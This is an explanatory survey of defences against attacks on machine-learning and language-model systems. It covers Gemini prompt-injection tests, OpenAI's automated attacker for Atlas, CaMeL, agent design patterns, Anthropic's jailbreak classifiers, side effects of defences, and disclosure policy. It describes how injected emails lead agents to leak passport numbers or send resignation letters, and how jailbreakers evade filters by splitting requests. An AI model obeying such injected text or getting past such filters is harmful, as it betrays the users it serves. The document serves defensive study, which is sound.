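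Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, claim to prove that no training or filtering inside such a model can guarantee perfect protection. Their preprint concerns control decisions, such as whether to refuse a request, call a tool or write to memory. Let s be the developer's instructions, u some untrusted text, and C(s, u) the model's probabilities for each control decision. The model has the security property they want if, for any two untrusted texts u and u′ with the same meaning,

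C(s, u) = C(s, u′)

Encoding a request differently or adding meaningless characters to it should never change whether a model complies. But researchers have found strings of apparent gibberish that make real models comply with requests they would otherwise refuse.

The argument has three parts. The first is about whether anything could tell from one of the model's internal vectors if the text came from a trusted source. If trusted and untrusted vectors are equally common, the best possible guess is wrong with probability

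P = ½(1 − TV)

where TV is the total variation distance, the same measure that Pathak and Sharma used for uploaded documents. At TV = 0.98, the guess is wrong 1 per cent of the time, and it is never wrong only if the two groups do not overlap at all. The second part is that attention mixes untrusted text into the vectors from which the model computes its control decisions. The third is that a finite amount of training cannot guarantee the same decision for each of the infinitely many ways to encode a text.

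The proof establishes less than the paper's title suggests. The overlap is obvious for single words, but models process words in context, and Pant and colleagues assume rather than prove that vectors that include context also overlap. Even without a perfect guarantee, the failure rate could still be very low. Their property also differs from resistance to prompt injection, because a model that obeyed every instruction in every email, however the sender encoded it, would satisfy the equation. The proof does not cover designs that separate trusted from untrusted text, or that use an outside program to control which tools the model may use. Pant and colleagues conclude that complete protection requires a design of this kind, and developers have moved towards such designs for more practical reasons.

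### Google DeepMind's attacks on Gemini

In May 2025, Google DeepMind published *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025), an unusually full account of how it tests its Gemini models. In the main scenario, the conversation already contains private information, such as the user's passport number. The user asks for a summary of their latest email, which an attacker wrote, and Gemini calls a function to fetch it. The attack succeeds only if Gemini then calls another function that sends the private information to the attacker.

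The attacker controls the email but not the user's request, and does not know the private information in advance. One injected text therefore has to work in many different conversations. In symbols, the attacker looks for the text x that maximises

E[A(M(q, d, x), d)]

where q is the user's request, d is the private information and M is the model's output. A is 1 if the output contains a function call that sends d to the attacker, and 0 otherwise. The average E is over the requests and secrets the attacker might encounter. Nobody outside can calculate it for real users, so the attacker practises on invented conversations. The researchers generated 2,000 of these for each scenario and measured success on 500 that they had kept out of the search.

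They used three automated searches:

- In Actor-Critic, one model proposes injections and another suggests improvements, guided by how probable the harmful function call has become.
- Beam Search starts from a plain request, adds random tokens to the end and keeps those that make the harmful call more probable.
- TAP has a model write many variants and keeps those whose results come closest to the intended call. It needs to see only Gemini's answers, whereas the other two also need probabilities.

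The first attacks targeted a version of Gemini 2.0 without defences, in 12 scenarios made by combining two tools, three kinds of secret and two text formats. In every scenario, at least one search found an injection that worked in more than 70 per cent of the test conversations. Finding a highly successful injection cost less than $10. Even randomly dropping vowels and changing capital letters raised one injection's success rate on new conversations from 4 to 32 per cent. The released product has further safeguards around the model, so these rates do not apply to real users.

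### Eight defences under fixed and adapted attacks

Shi and colleagues then added eight defences, one at a time, in a scenario with a calendar invitation and a passport number. They first used injections developed against the undefended model. Then they repeated the searches with each defence in place, so that the attacks could adapt to it. These are the success rates of the best of the three attacks:

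| Defence | How it works | Fixed attacks | Adapted attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Examples in the prompt | Describes prompt injection and shows some cases | 67.6% | 98.4% |
| Spotlighting | Marks the retrieved text and tells the model to distrust it | 75.2% | 82.4% |
| Paraphrasing | Another model rewords the retrieved text | 77.4% | 95.2% |
| Warning | Tells the model, after the retrieved text, not to reveal private information | 5.8% | 10.8% |
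| Perplexity filter | Rejects text that a language model finds improbable | 99.8% | 75.0% |
| Self-reflection | The same model checks the retrieved text and its own response | 44.2% | 66.2% |
| Retrieved-data classifier | A second model compares the response with the retrieved text | 68.2% | 14.8% |
| User-instruction classifier | A second model compares the response with the user's request alone | 0.4% | 3.0% |

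Adapting the attacks raised the best success rate against six of the eight defences. The fixed attacks did better against the perplexity filter and the retrieved-data classifier, probably because the defended model gave the adapted attacks' searches poor feedback. A real attacker could try both kinds, so each defence should be judged by the higher figure in its row. By that standard, six of the defences let an attack through at least 66 per cent of the time. Testing only with adapted attacks would have made the retrieved-data classifier look far better than it was.

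These results agree with *The Attacker Moves Second*, in which adaptive attacks broke all 12 published defences. *AutoPI* (2026) also cites a test of eight agent defences, in which attackers with full access to the model succeeded against each one more than half the time.

The warning and the user-instruction classifier held up best. The warning resembles the examples in the prompt, but it comes after the attacker's text instead of before it, and this placement seems to have made a large difference. The classifier never sees the attacker's text, so the attacker cannot address it directly. It only has to judge whether sending a passport number is a plausible way to summarise a meeting invitation.

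The warning and the classifiers may have done well partly because the test was simple. Every attack tried to cause a single extra function call, and Shi and colleagues suspect that both defences would struggle with longer, more complex attacks. The warning could also hinder a user who wants the assistant to give an airline a passport number.

### Training and retesting Gemini 2.5

Google DeepMind used the successful attacks to train Gemini 2.5, and the two best defences helped to produce the training data. The researchers worked in three steps:

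1. They generated a wide range of conversations, with many different tools and kinds of private information.
2. They inserted injections that worked. The three searches supplied the first ones, and a language model used these to write many thousands of variations.
3. They generated good responses by running Gemini with the warning in its prompt and keeping the cases where the attack failed. The user-instruction classifier then helped them remove any response that still tried to follow the injection.

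Fine-tuning on these examples taught the model to carry out the user's request and ignore the injected one. A defence that would be awkward in a product could therefore still be useful for writing training examples. The researchers also used reinforcement learning.

They then ran new searches against Gemini 2.5. The training data included attacks that used the email function but none that used the calendar function, so they could test whether the training carried over to a new tool.

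| Scenario | Attack | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Email | TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email | Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email | Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar | TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar | Actor-Critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar | Beam Search | 98.6% | 0% |

The average success rate fell from 89 to 42 per cent. Attacks that relied on random tokens almost stopped working, but TAP, which uses ordinary language, still nearly always succeeded with the calendar.

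The new model did much better on a fixed test. Shi and colleagues used 1,799 prompts containing injections developed against Gemini 2.0, with tools that were not in the training data. The injections succeeded 92 per cent of the time against the old model and 18 per cent against the new one. They say that they would have overestimated the new model's robustness without the new searches.

The comparison cannot show how much of the change came from adversarial training, because Gemini 2.5 differed from its predecessor in many other ways. Some of those differences may have made it easier to attack. The researchers had occasionally found that models became more vulnerable as they got better at following instructions, and they think Gemini 2.5's greater ability probably explains why TAP became only slightly less effective. Their claim that the training did not noticeably harm the model's usefulness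 is also uncertain, because the high public leaderboard score they cite does not show whether the model would have been better without the training.

Adding the warning to Gemini 2.5 cut TAP's success rate with the calendar from 94.6 to 6.2 per cent. TAP succeeded 10.8 per cent of the time against Gemini 2.0 with the same warning, so the warning accounted for most of the protection. Shi and colleagues concluded that adversarial training is necessary but not sufficient. They had trained and tested with the same three kinds of search, so they could not say how well the model would resist others. They advise combining training with safeguards outside the model.

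### OpenAI's automated attacker

In October 2025, OpenAI launched Atlas, a browser in which ChatGPT can read pages, click and type for the user. Fortune (2025) reported that users soon demonstrated prompt injections against it, including one that hid copy-to-clipboard actions in a page's buttons. Atlas already had some containment, such as a logged-out mode in which the agent works without the user's account credentials.

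Two months later, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) described an automated attacker, a language model trained by reinforcement learning to find injections. Before settling on an attack, it can test a draft in a simulator, which runs the Atlas agent on the draft and returns the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker then revises the draft and tries again. OpenAI hopes to find attacks before outsiders do, because they can't see this reasoning. According to the company, its attacker can lead the agent through harmful tasks of tens or hundreds of steps, and it used some strategies that human testers had not.

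In OpenAI's example, the attacker puts an email in the user's inbox with instructions to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. The user later asks the agent to write an out-of-office reply. The agent finds the email, follows the instructions and resigns on the user's behalf.

OpenAI trained a new version of the agent on such attacks and released it to all Atlas users. It also strengthened the safeguards around the model, since a record of an attack can show where monitoring or the agent's instructions failed. The Decoder reported that the updated agent flagged the resignation email, so the update dealt with a known attack, but OpenAI published no attack success rates from before or after the update. According to Tech Digest, the company declined to say whether the changes had measurably reduced successful attacks.

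A larger version of this approach followed in July 2026, when *GPT-Red* (Wallace, 2026) described an attacker that trained against a varied group of defending agents while they were also training. The training used computing on the scale of some of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning runs. OpenAI then used the attacker, GPT-Red, to train GPT-5.6, which it considers its most robust model against prompt injection so far.

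This is much closer to the min-max form of adversarial training than a fixed collection of attacks is. GPT-Red reliably broke OpenAI's previous models up to GPT-5.5, which shows how incomplete the earlier repairs were. Outsiders with comparable resources and different attacks still need to test the claim about GPT-5.6. Other developers have adopted similar methods, and *PIPETTE* (2026) describes pairing automated red teaming with adversarial training as common practice in industry.

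Company reports are good evidence that a weakness existed, because one working attack proves it, but weaker evidence that a remedy worked. The company chooses which attacks to try and which results to publish, and it often changes the model, its instructions and its filters at the same time. It rarely keeps an otherwise identical version without the new defence for comparison. Unnoticed attacks are not counted, so a fall in reported attacks may mean that the defences have improved or that attackers have become harder to spot.

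### Limiting what a fooled agent can do

OpenAI's post on Atlas says that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Earlier that month, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre had warned that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection and advised them to reduce its risk and impact instead, Storyboard18 reported. The title of the Centre's post, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, refers to a similar type of attack on databases.

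By March 2026, OpenAI was also stressing the need to limit the damage from attacks. According to its *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), effective attacks had come to resemble the tricks fraudsters use on people. Outside researchers had reported an email that looked like a routine message about a company restructuring. It asked the reader's assistant to submit an employee's name and address to a "compliance validation system" and claimed the assistant was fully authorised to do so. In tests with one particular user request, the attack worked half the time.

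A filter for hostile inputs usually misses an email like this, because catching it requires detecting a lie, often without any information about the company. OpenAI compares the agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. The employer expects some customers to deceive the worker, so it limits the size of refunds and flags suspicious messages.

OpenAI analyses an attack in terms of a source and a sink. The source is where the attacker's text gets in, such as a web page, and the sink is an action that can cause harm, such as sending data to a third party. An agent that browses the web has too many sources to close, but the developer can put checks on the sinks. ChatGPT's Safe Url safeguard is designed to detect when the assistant is about to send a third party something it learned in the conversation. It then either shows the user the information and asks for approval, or blocks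 the transmission and tells the assistant to find another way.

This protection guarantees only that the agent will not quietly leak user data through a web address, as OpenAI explains in its account of link safety. It doesn't guarantee that the page is trustworthy or that browsing is safe in general. Asking for approval also relies on users to read each request, and people who see many harmless ones may stop paying attention.

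*Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, describes working attacks that stole data through browser agents. The company does not name the products because the vendors declined to coordinate disclosure. It recommends separating websites more strictly by extending the same-origin policy to agents. Browsers already use this policy to stop code on one website from reading data on another, but an agent that can see every open tab may carry data between sites.

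### An email task in CaMeL

CaMeL is a research system that does not depend on the model resisting the attack. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues described it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). They assume that an attacker can fool any model that reads untrusted text, and they use ordinary software to limit the consequences. Suppose a user writes, "Send the March budget to the address in Priya's latest email." CaMeL handles the task in four steps:

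1. A planning model sees the request but none of the user's emails. It writes a short program that fetches Priya's latest email, extracts an address from it, finds the budget and sends the budget to that address.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. To extract the address, it calls a second model that can read the email but cannot use any tools. This model may return only an email address.
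3. The interpreter labels every value with where it came from and who may read it. The address came from Priya's email, for example, and only colleagues may read the budget.
4. Before every action, the interpreter checks the labels against a set of security rules. If the rules do not allow the action, it stops or asks the user.

Now suppose an attacker has taken over Priya's account, and the email contains instructions to delete the user's files and send the budget to an outside address. The instruction to delete files has no effect, because the planning model never receives it and the reading model has no tools. The reading model may still return the attacker's address, since its output only has to be an email address. The program would then send the budget to the wrong person, even though every step of the plan was correct. The labels prevent this because they let the interpreter detect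 that the recipient isn't allowed to read the budget.

This protection does not require anyone to have seen the attack before, but somebody has to write good security rules. Rules that are too loose may let the attacker's address through, while very strict ones produce constant requests for approval. CaMeL also does not stop an email from misleading the reading model about its contents, so a summary can still be false. It cannot easily handle a request such as "do whatever Priya asks in her email", because the plan would have to come from the untrusted text.

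These restrictions make the system somewhat less useful. On AgentDojo, a standard set of tasks for agents, CaMeL completed 77 per cent of the tasks with its security guarantee, compared with 84 per cent for an undefended system. Shi and colleagues mention CaMeL as an outside safeguard that could complement adversarial training.

### Design patterns for agents

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) collects six ways to build agents that all aim to prevent untrusted text from triggering a harmful action after the agent has read it.

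- **Action selector:** the model only chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results.
- **Plan then execute:** the model chooses its actions before it reads any untrusted text. The text can change details, such as the wording of a message, but cannot add an action.
- **Map-reduce:** a separate, restricted model reads each document, and the system combines their limited answers, so that one bad document cannot affect how the others are read.
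- **Dual model:** one model uses the tools and another reads untrusted text. The first handles the second's output only as named variables, without seeing what they contain.
- **Code then execute:** the model writes a program for the task, as in CaMeL.
- **Context minimisation:** the system removes text from the prompt once it is no longer needed. A user's request might become a database query, for instance, and then disappear before the model writes its answer.

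The choice depends mostly on what the agent has to do. A bot that answers questions about deliveries can work from a fixed list of actions. A general browser agent such as Atlas is much harder to fit into these patterns, because it often has to read a page before deciding what to do next. Developers of such agents may have to rely more on training, approval requests and limits on account access.

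*ALIBI* (Wu and Nita-Rotaru, 2026) provides some direct evidence that separation works better than instructions. In its comparison of remedies for AI systems that review code, telling a model to distrust certain text helped little, while keeping that text away from the model's reasoning often helped much more. The paper did not test the most effective remedy against attacks adapted to it.

### Anthropic's constitutional classifiers

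In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker, so a system cannot rely on the user's request to judge whether an action is legitimate. Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are filters meant to stop its Claude models from giving dangerous help, mainly with chemical and biological weapons. The "constitution" is a written list of what the filters should allow and what they should block. A language model uses the list to generate harmless and harmful examples in many styles, and Anthropic trains the filters on them. The filters limit the harm a jailbreak can do without changing the model itself. When testers find a new kind of attack, Anthropic can revise the list and generate more examples.

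*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) described the first versions of two filters for Claude. One checked the user's prompt, and the other checked the answer while Claude was writing it and could stop it partway through. Outside testers spent an estimated 3,000 hours searching a prototype for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get detailed answers to most of a set of forbidden questions, but found none.

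Anthropic's prototype filter refused too many harmless requests to be practical. Anthropic redesigned it, and the new version raised the refusal rate in ordinary use by only 0.38 percentage points, while adding 23.7 per cent to the cost of running the model. In a public test of a redesigned system in February 2025, four participants got past the filters on all eight questions, and one of them had a universal jailbreak. The long test of the prototype was therefore not good evidence about a version people could use. Anthropic still began using such filters in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4.

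Later testing showed that attackers could get past separate filters for prompts and answers. They could split a harmful request into parts that looked innocent, or get the model to disguise its answer so that it made sense only to someone who had seen the question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that reads the answer together with the conversation that led to it. This made both attacks harder but required more computing.

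To reduce computing, the researchers put a lightweight check in front of the more demanding one. The first check screens every exchange and passes on only suspicious ones. It can raise many false alarms because an alarm leads to a closer look rather than an immediate refusal. They also added probes that read Claude's internal vectors, which the model computes anyway. The complete system used about one fortieth of the computing of their first full-conversation filter and refused 0.05 per cent of ordinary traffic. The saving is relative to that filter, so it is not directly comparable with the 23.7 per cent figure for the 2025 version.

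The new filter improved when given more context, whereas the best classifier in the Gemini tests did well with less, because the two face different threats. In a prompt injection, the user's request is trustworthy, so a classifier can safely ignore the attacker's text. In a jailbreak, the attacker writes the request, but the filter may need it to interpret the answer.

Cunningham and colleagues report strong protection against universal jailbreaks in more than 1,700 hours of testing. Hours are a rough measure, because a skilled tester may achieve more in a day than an unskilled one does in a month. Universal jailbreaks are also hard to achieve, and an attacker who needs the answer to only one dangerous question does not need one.

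## How organisations choose a defence once a weakness is known

An organisation that has found a weakness usually has several remedies to choose from. A bank that learns criminals can fool its fraud model might retrain the model, filter its inputs or ask customers to confirm unusual payments. The best choice depends on what each remedy costs, how likely an attack is and whether the remedy makes some other attack easier.

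### Robust models that reveal their training data

Adversarial training can make it easier to work out whose records a model was trained on. Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019) showed this in *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* using membership tests, attacks that privacy auditors use. Such a leak can be harmful even if the attacker learns nothing else. For example, if a hospital trained a model on its patients' records, a membership test could reveal that someone was a patient there.

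A simple test guesses that an image came from the training set if the model is confident enough in the image's correct label. Half of the images tested came from the training set, so random guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. On CIFAR-10, the test was right 57.4 per cent of the time for an ordinary model and 74.9 per cent for an adversarially trained one.

A second test did slightly better against the robust model, at 75.7 per cent. It runs an adversarial attack on the image, then checks the model's confidence. This works because adversarial training makes the model's answers stable around its training images, but much less so around new ones. Under attack, the robust model correctly labelled 96 per cent of its training images and 47 per cent of new ones. An image that the model still labels correctly under attack is therefore more likely to come from the training set.

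Song and colleagues measure the leak by how much a test improves on guessing:

advantage = 2 × (accuracy − 0.5)

By this measure, adversarial training raised the attacker's advantage from 15 to 51 per cent. Both figures are worst cases, because the researchers chose the confidence threshold that gave the attacker the best result. A real attacker would have to estimate the threshold, for instance by training similar models.

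All six defences in the study increased the leak, but some increased it much more than others. Two forms of adversarial training gave almost the same accuracy under attack, 46.6 and 46.5 per cent, but the best membership test was right 75.7 per cent of the time against the first and 67.1 per cent against the second. A developer who has decided on adversarial training can therefore reduce the leak by comparing methods before choosing one.

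### Why defences have side effects

Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2023), in *SoK*, a systematisation of earlier research, collected many results of this kind and looked for a common explanation. They conjecture that most side effects come from overfitting and memorisation. A model overfits if it does better on its training data than on new data. It has memorised a particular record if it gets that record right only because it trained on it:

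memorisation = P(correct | trained with the record) − P(correct | trained without it)

A defence often changes one or both of these, which in turn affects attacks that have nothing to do with the defence's purpose. One important factor is how far the training records lie from the decision boundary, where the model's answer switches from one label to another. Another is how much the model's answers on training records differ from its answers on other records. Some of the expected effects are:

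| Defence | Effect on the model | Risk that should fall | Risk that should rise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adversarial training | Boundary moves away from training records, but answers on them become more distinctive | Adversarial examples | Membership tests |
| Differential privacy | Answers on training records become less distinctive, but the boundary moves closer | Membership tests | Adversarial examples |
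| Removing unusual records | Model loses rare but genuine examples | Poisoning | Worse treatment of minority groups |
| Training for equal treatment of groups | Model memorises some records from minority groups | Discrimination | Membership tests on those records |

The framework is more useful for choosing what to test than for predicting the result, because the factors can have opposite effects. For example, adversarial training moves the boundary away from the training records, which should by itself make membership tests harder. Yet the membership tests of Song and colleagues became more accurate, so the more distinctive answers must have had a larger effect. Much of the evidence also consists of correlations from separate studies that used different models and data. According to *Amulet* (2025), which describes a software library for testing these interactions, researchers still lack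 a comprehensive evaluation of the factors behind them.

### Predicting which defences conflict

Sometimes one defence disables another. For instance, a company can watermark its model by planting a harmless backdoor that makes it give a particular answer whenever a white square appears in an image. If a rival's model gives the same answer to images with the square, the company has evidence of theft. But later removing backdoors from the company's model will tend to remove the watermark too.

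In *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts*, Duddu, Zhang and Asokan (2025) fine-tuned a watermarked model on clean, small pictures of clothing. The watermark's success rate fell from 99.9 to 10.2 per cent, about the same as in a model that had never been watermarked.

Their method, Def\Con, predicts such conflicts without training any models. It takes two defences in the order in which a developer would apply them and asks up to four questions:

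1. Do both defences act at the same stage, whether before, during or after training? If so, go to question 2. Otherwise, go to question 3.
2. Does the later defence change the whole model or the whole dataset? If so, it will probably override the earlier one, so they conflict. If it changes only some records or answers, or nothing at all, they are compatible.
3. Does the earlier defence make use of a weakness, as a watermark uses a backdoor? If not, they are compatible.
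4. Does the later defence protect against that weakness, even as a side effect? If so, they conflict. If not, they are compatible.

The researchers report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of compatible pairs and the share of conflicting pairs that the method identifies correctly. A method that called every pair compatible would score 50 per cent. Def\Con scored 90 per cent on eight pairs from earlier studies, with one mistake. However, the researchers had refined the method using earlier work, so this was not an independent test.

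The better test involved 30 pairs of defences that nobody had tried before. Def\Con was right about 27 of them. It identified all 22 compatible pairs but only five of the eight that conflicted, which gave it a balanced accuracy of 81 per cent. One of the three missed conflicts disappeared when the researchers adjusted the defences' settings, which raised the score to 86 per cent. An older rule, under which defences are compatible if they act at different stages, scored 40 per cent on the first set and 36 per cent on the second.

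Missed conflicts between defences matter most to a security team, because it would believe that both defences worked. In one case, the researchers adversarially trained a model and then pruned it to remove backdoors. Accuracy under attack fell from 77 to 46 per cent on the clothing pictures, and from 37 per cent to zero on a set of faces. No setting they tried prevented this. They suspect that some of the weights that store backdoors also help the model resist adversarial examples.

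Duddu and colleagues tested the method on only these two image datasets, with fairly small networks. They left out ten pairs in which both defences act during training, because combining them would have required modifying the defences. Def\Con also checks only whether one defence disables another, so a developer with no privacy defence would not learn from it that adversarial training makes membership tests easier.

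The method can still save time by ruling out bad combinations, but a developer needs to test the rest. The tests should cover the whole system after each new remedy, including risks the remedy was not meant to affect. For example, a team that prunes a model to remove a backdoor should repeat its tests for adversarial examples. It should also search for new attacks, because the old ones were designed for the unpruned model.

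### The case against robust models

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, argue that most companies should not build robust models. Robust models are expensive and make more mistakes on ordinary inputs, while attacks are rare and companies can often prevent them by other means.

Their argument compares the expected cost of errors. Let A be the accuracy of an ordinary model and z the accuracy that a robust model gives up. A fraction p of inputs are attacks, an ordinary error costs cₙ, and a successful attack costs cₐ. The formula assumes that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, while the robust model gets attacks wrong only as often as it gets ordinary inputs wrong. The expected costs per input are then

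ordinary model: cₙ(1 − p)(1 − A) + cₐp

robust model: (1 − A + z)(cₙ(1 − p) + cₐp)

If both kinds of error are equally harmful, the robust and undefended models perform equally well when z = pA, where z is the accuracy lost by using the robust model, p is the share of inputs that are attacks and A is the undefended model's accuracy. With an accuracy of 95 per cent and attacks in 1 per cent of inputs, the robust model must lose no more than 0.95 percentage points to match the undefended one. In Bunzel's comparison of robust and undefended image models, average losses were 3.5 to 17.5 points, so few robust models would stay within that limit.

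But the result changes a great deal if attacks cost more than ordinary errors. If a successful attack costs r times as much, the break-even point becomes

z = rpA / (1 − p + rp)

With r = 10 and the other figures unchanged, the robust model can lose up to 8.7 points and still be worth using. Raff and colleagues acknowledge that the difference in cost can be much larger than tenfold. For example, an honest borrower who should not have been given a loan may still repay some of it, whereas a criminal may send the money to a country that won't help recover it.

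Two other considerations favour the ordinary model. The formula treats a robust model as nearly immune to attack, which even the best image models are not. It also leaves out the computation needed for training. Raff and colleagues say that robust training can easily take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary training. The ten-move search takes only nine times as much, but robust models often need more data as well.

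### Cheaper measures outside the model

Raff and colleagues would rather make attacks harder to carry out. Their suggestions are mostly ordinary security measures:

- A company can require a credit card or a security key before anyone can use the model. Attackers then have to get past this check before they can begin experimenting.
- Hand-written rules can limit what the model's answer is allowed to trigger.
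- Retraining the model every few months can make an attack stop working. In one study they cite, attackers with imperfect knowledge of a model succeeded at most 33 per cent of the time, compared with 100 per cent for attackers who knew everything about it.
- To protect training data, a company can attach a digital signature to each record and its label. Any later change to either will make the signature invalid.

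These measures have drawbacks too, such as extra work for staff and inconvenience for customers. Signatures can't help if the attacker altered the record before the company signed it. But most of these measures work even if no one knows why the model is vulnerable, and they do not reduce its accuracy.

The weakest part of the argument is the likelihood of attack, which Raff and colleagues estimate mostly by judgement. They treat the chance of poisoning as close to zero, partly because an attacker who had to alter a lot of data would find an easier method. That estimate looks too low for models trained on web data, since Carlini and colleagues found that poisoning was cheap and Souly and colleagues found that a few hundred documents were enough. It is more reasonable for a company that trains a small model on its own records.

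An attack can also become more likely after a company has chosen its defence. Criminals may ignore a model while stolen passwords are easier to use, then turn to it once the company improves its other security. Raff and colleagues expect this to happen eventually and advise companies to include robustness in their long-term plans. They also make exceptions for governments, banks and companies whose models many others depend on, because attackers have more to gain from these targets.

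### An invented example: three remedies for a fraud model

A bank is one of the exceptions, but it still has to decide whether a robust model is worth the money. Suppose, using invented figures, that the bank's model checks a million payments a year and classifies 95 per cent of the ordinary ones correctly. Each mistake on an ordinary payment costs $10. Criminals also disguise 1,000 payments to fool the model. Without a defence, all of these attacks succeed, and each costs the bank $500.

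The bank is considering three remedies:

- **A robust model** stops 70 per cent of the attacks but is right about only 92 per cent of ordinary payments. It costs an extra $100,000 a year.
- **Confirmation by the customer** for unusual payments also stops 70 per cent of the attacks and leaves the model unchanged. It costs $150,000 a year, including the business lost by annoying customers.
- **A run-time detector** costs $50,000 a year and wrongly blocks a further 1 per cent of ordinary payments, at $10 each. It stops 80 per cent of known attacks, but only 20 per cent once criminals have adapted to it.

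The expected yearly costs, in thousands of dollars, are:

| Remedy | Ordinary mistakes | Successful attacks | Running cost | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 500 | 500 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Robust model | 799 | 150 | 100 | 1,049 |
| Customer confirmation | 500 | 150 | 150 | 800 |
| Detector, known attacks | 599 | 100 | 50 | 749 |
| Detector, adapted attacks | 599 | 400 | 50 | 1,049 |

The robust model prevents $350,000 of fraud, but its extra mistakes on ordinary payments cost about $300,000, and the remaining benefit does not cover the cost of training. The detector is worse than doing nothing once criminals adapt to it. A bank that tested it only on known attacks would wrongly choose it as the best option, even if every other figure in the bank's calculation were correct.

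Larger losses can justify using two remedies together. If the robust model and customer confirmation fail independently, only 9 per cent of attacks get past both. The combination becomes cheaper than confirmation alone once a successful attack costs more than about $1,900. But the bank would need to test whether the failures are independent. A criminal who has taken over a customer's phone might be able to confirm the payment and use the customer's history to make it look normal to the model.

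### Estimating how likely an attack is

The share of inputs that are attacks is usually the hardest figure to obtain. Raff and colleagues recommend having experts check a random sample of the model's decisions. If they check 3,000 and find no attacks, the bank can be about 95 per cent confident that attacks make up less than 0.1 per cent of its payments. Attacks make up 0.1 per cent of payments in the invented example, so a much smaller sample could easily miss a problem that costs half a million dollars a year. Checking a sample also works only if the experts can recognise an attack.

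Public records of attacks are another source. The US non-profit research organisation MITRE keeps a catalogue called ATLAS that includes case studies of attacks on AI systems. Raff and colleagues took most of their cases from it, leaving out those that no other source described in detail and those in which people had done all the work by hand, such as when Twitter users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post racist messages. After adding some well-known research papers, they had eight cases.

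Three of the eight were academic experiments, including one in which a printed sticker on a hat defeated face recognition. Raff and colleagues point out that a large, strange sticker is a poor disguise if a human guard is watching. In another case, researchers evaded one part of Proofpoint's spam filter, but other parts continued to work.

Only one of the cases involves criminals who clearly made money. They used stolen photographs and deepfakes to get past face recognition at a Chinese government tax office, and obtained $77 million through false invoices. Raff and colleagues suggest that the office should have registered people in person and given each of them a cryptographic key. That would have stopped this fraud without making the face recognition more robust.

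A robust model was one of the few workable remedies for Cylance, an antivirus company. Researchers extracted its program's list of trusted software and found that adding text from the list to a malicious file made the program treat the file as harmless. Spammers had used much the same trick in the early 2000s. Cylance could not easily restrict access to its model because it sold the program to home users, who could study it for as long as they liked.

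These cases show what attackers can do, but not how often they do it, because some victims never notice an attack and others keep it quiet. Raff and colleagues also relied on judgement to match each case to a remedy, and did not test their suggestions on the systems involved. An organisation can still use a case study to check whether an attacker would need the same access to its own system, and whether the attacker could achieve the same result more easily.

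Many companies may not have anyone to do this work. Raff and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Siva Kumar and others in which only six of 28 companies, from 11 industries, were ready to assign staff to building robust models. The sample is small and predates ChatGPT, so it is weak evidence about companies today. The study also doesn't show whether the other 22 had considered the risk and decided it was low. Raff and colleagues think most practitioners are unfamiliar with these attacks, and cite two later studies in support.

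### Why developers leave known flaws in place

A developer that knows about a flaw may still decide not to repair it. *Securing AI* (Lohn and Hoffman, 2022), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, gives four reasons.

A known weakness may have no complete repair. In a competition to protect image classifiers against small alterations to images, the winning model still failed more than half the time under attack.

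The repair may also reduce the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs too much. The same winning model classified 62 per cent of ordinary images correctly, down from 79 per cent.

Retraining a model can cost more than fixing the flaw seems to be worth. OpenAI found a bug that affected GPT-3, its main language model at the time, but decided it was not serious enough to justify spending an estimated $4.6 million on retraining.

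Finally, a repair may make another attack easier. Lohn and Hoffman give the example of a defence that stops attackers from hiding a tank in an image but makes it easier to make one appear where there is none. They describe the evidence as early, but the later work on side effects supports the general point.

These problems affect how researchers should report a flaw. Software security researchers usually tell the vendor privately, wait for a patch and then publish. If no patch is coming, waiting leaves users exposed to a risk they don't know about. According to Lohn and Hoffman, the British government did not disclose flaws in products it considered "vulnerable-by-design", because fixing one flaw in such a product would not make it secure. The same policy in machine learning could leave users of many systems uninformed.

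Lohn and Hoffman want researchers to inform users as well as vendors, and to emphasise containment more than patches. A user who learns that face recognition on a phone is easy to fool can turn it off, or keep sensitive files elsewhere. The operator of a camera system can add a second kind of sensor.

Lohn and Hoffman also recommend publishing working attacks more often. Security teams can usually tell whether ordinary software is vulnerable from its version number. The version number is a less reliable guide for a model that adapts to each user's voice or face, since an attack may work on one copy and fail on another, and the team may have to try the attack to find out. Lohn and Hoffman consider publishing attacks on models less risky than publishing attacks on ordinary software because attacks on models tend to be unreliable outside the laboratory. For example, a pattern painted on a missile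 launcher has to work from every camera angle, and one clear frame may be enough to reveal the launcher.

Attacks on language models fit this description less well. The repeated-word attack on ChatGPT, for example, needed no special equipment or access. Publishing such an attack before the vendor has responded gives criminals something they can use immediately, so Nasr and colleagues had good reason to wait 90 days.

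The expected shift of responsibility from vendors to users has also been uneven. OpenAI runs ChatGPT on its own computers, so it could protect every user at once by adding a filter for repeated words. Users could not have added that filter themselves. A company that downloads and fine-tunes an open model is in the position Lohn and Hoffman describe. It has to choose and apply its own defences, and retest them whenever it retrains the model.
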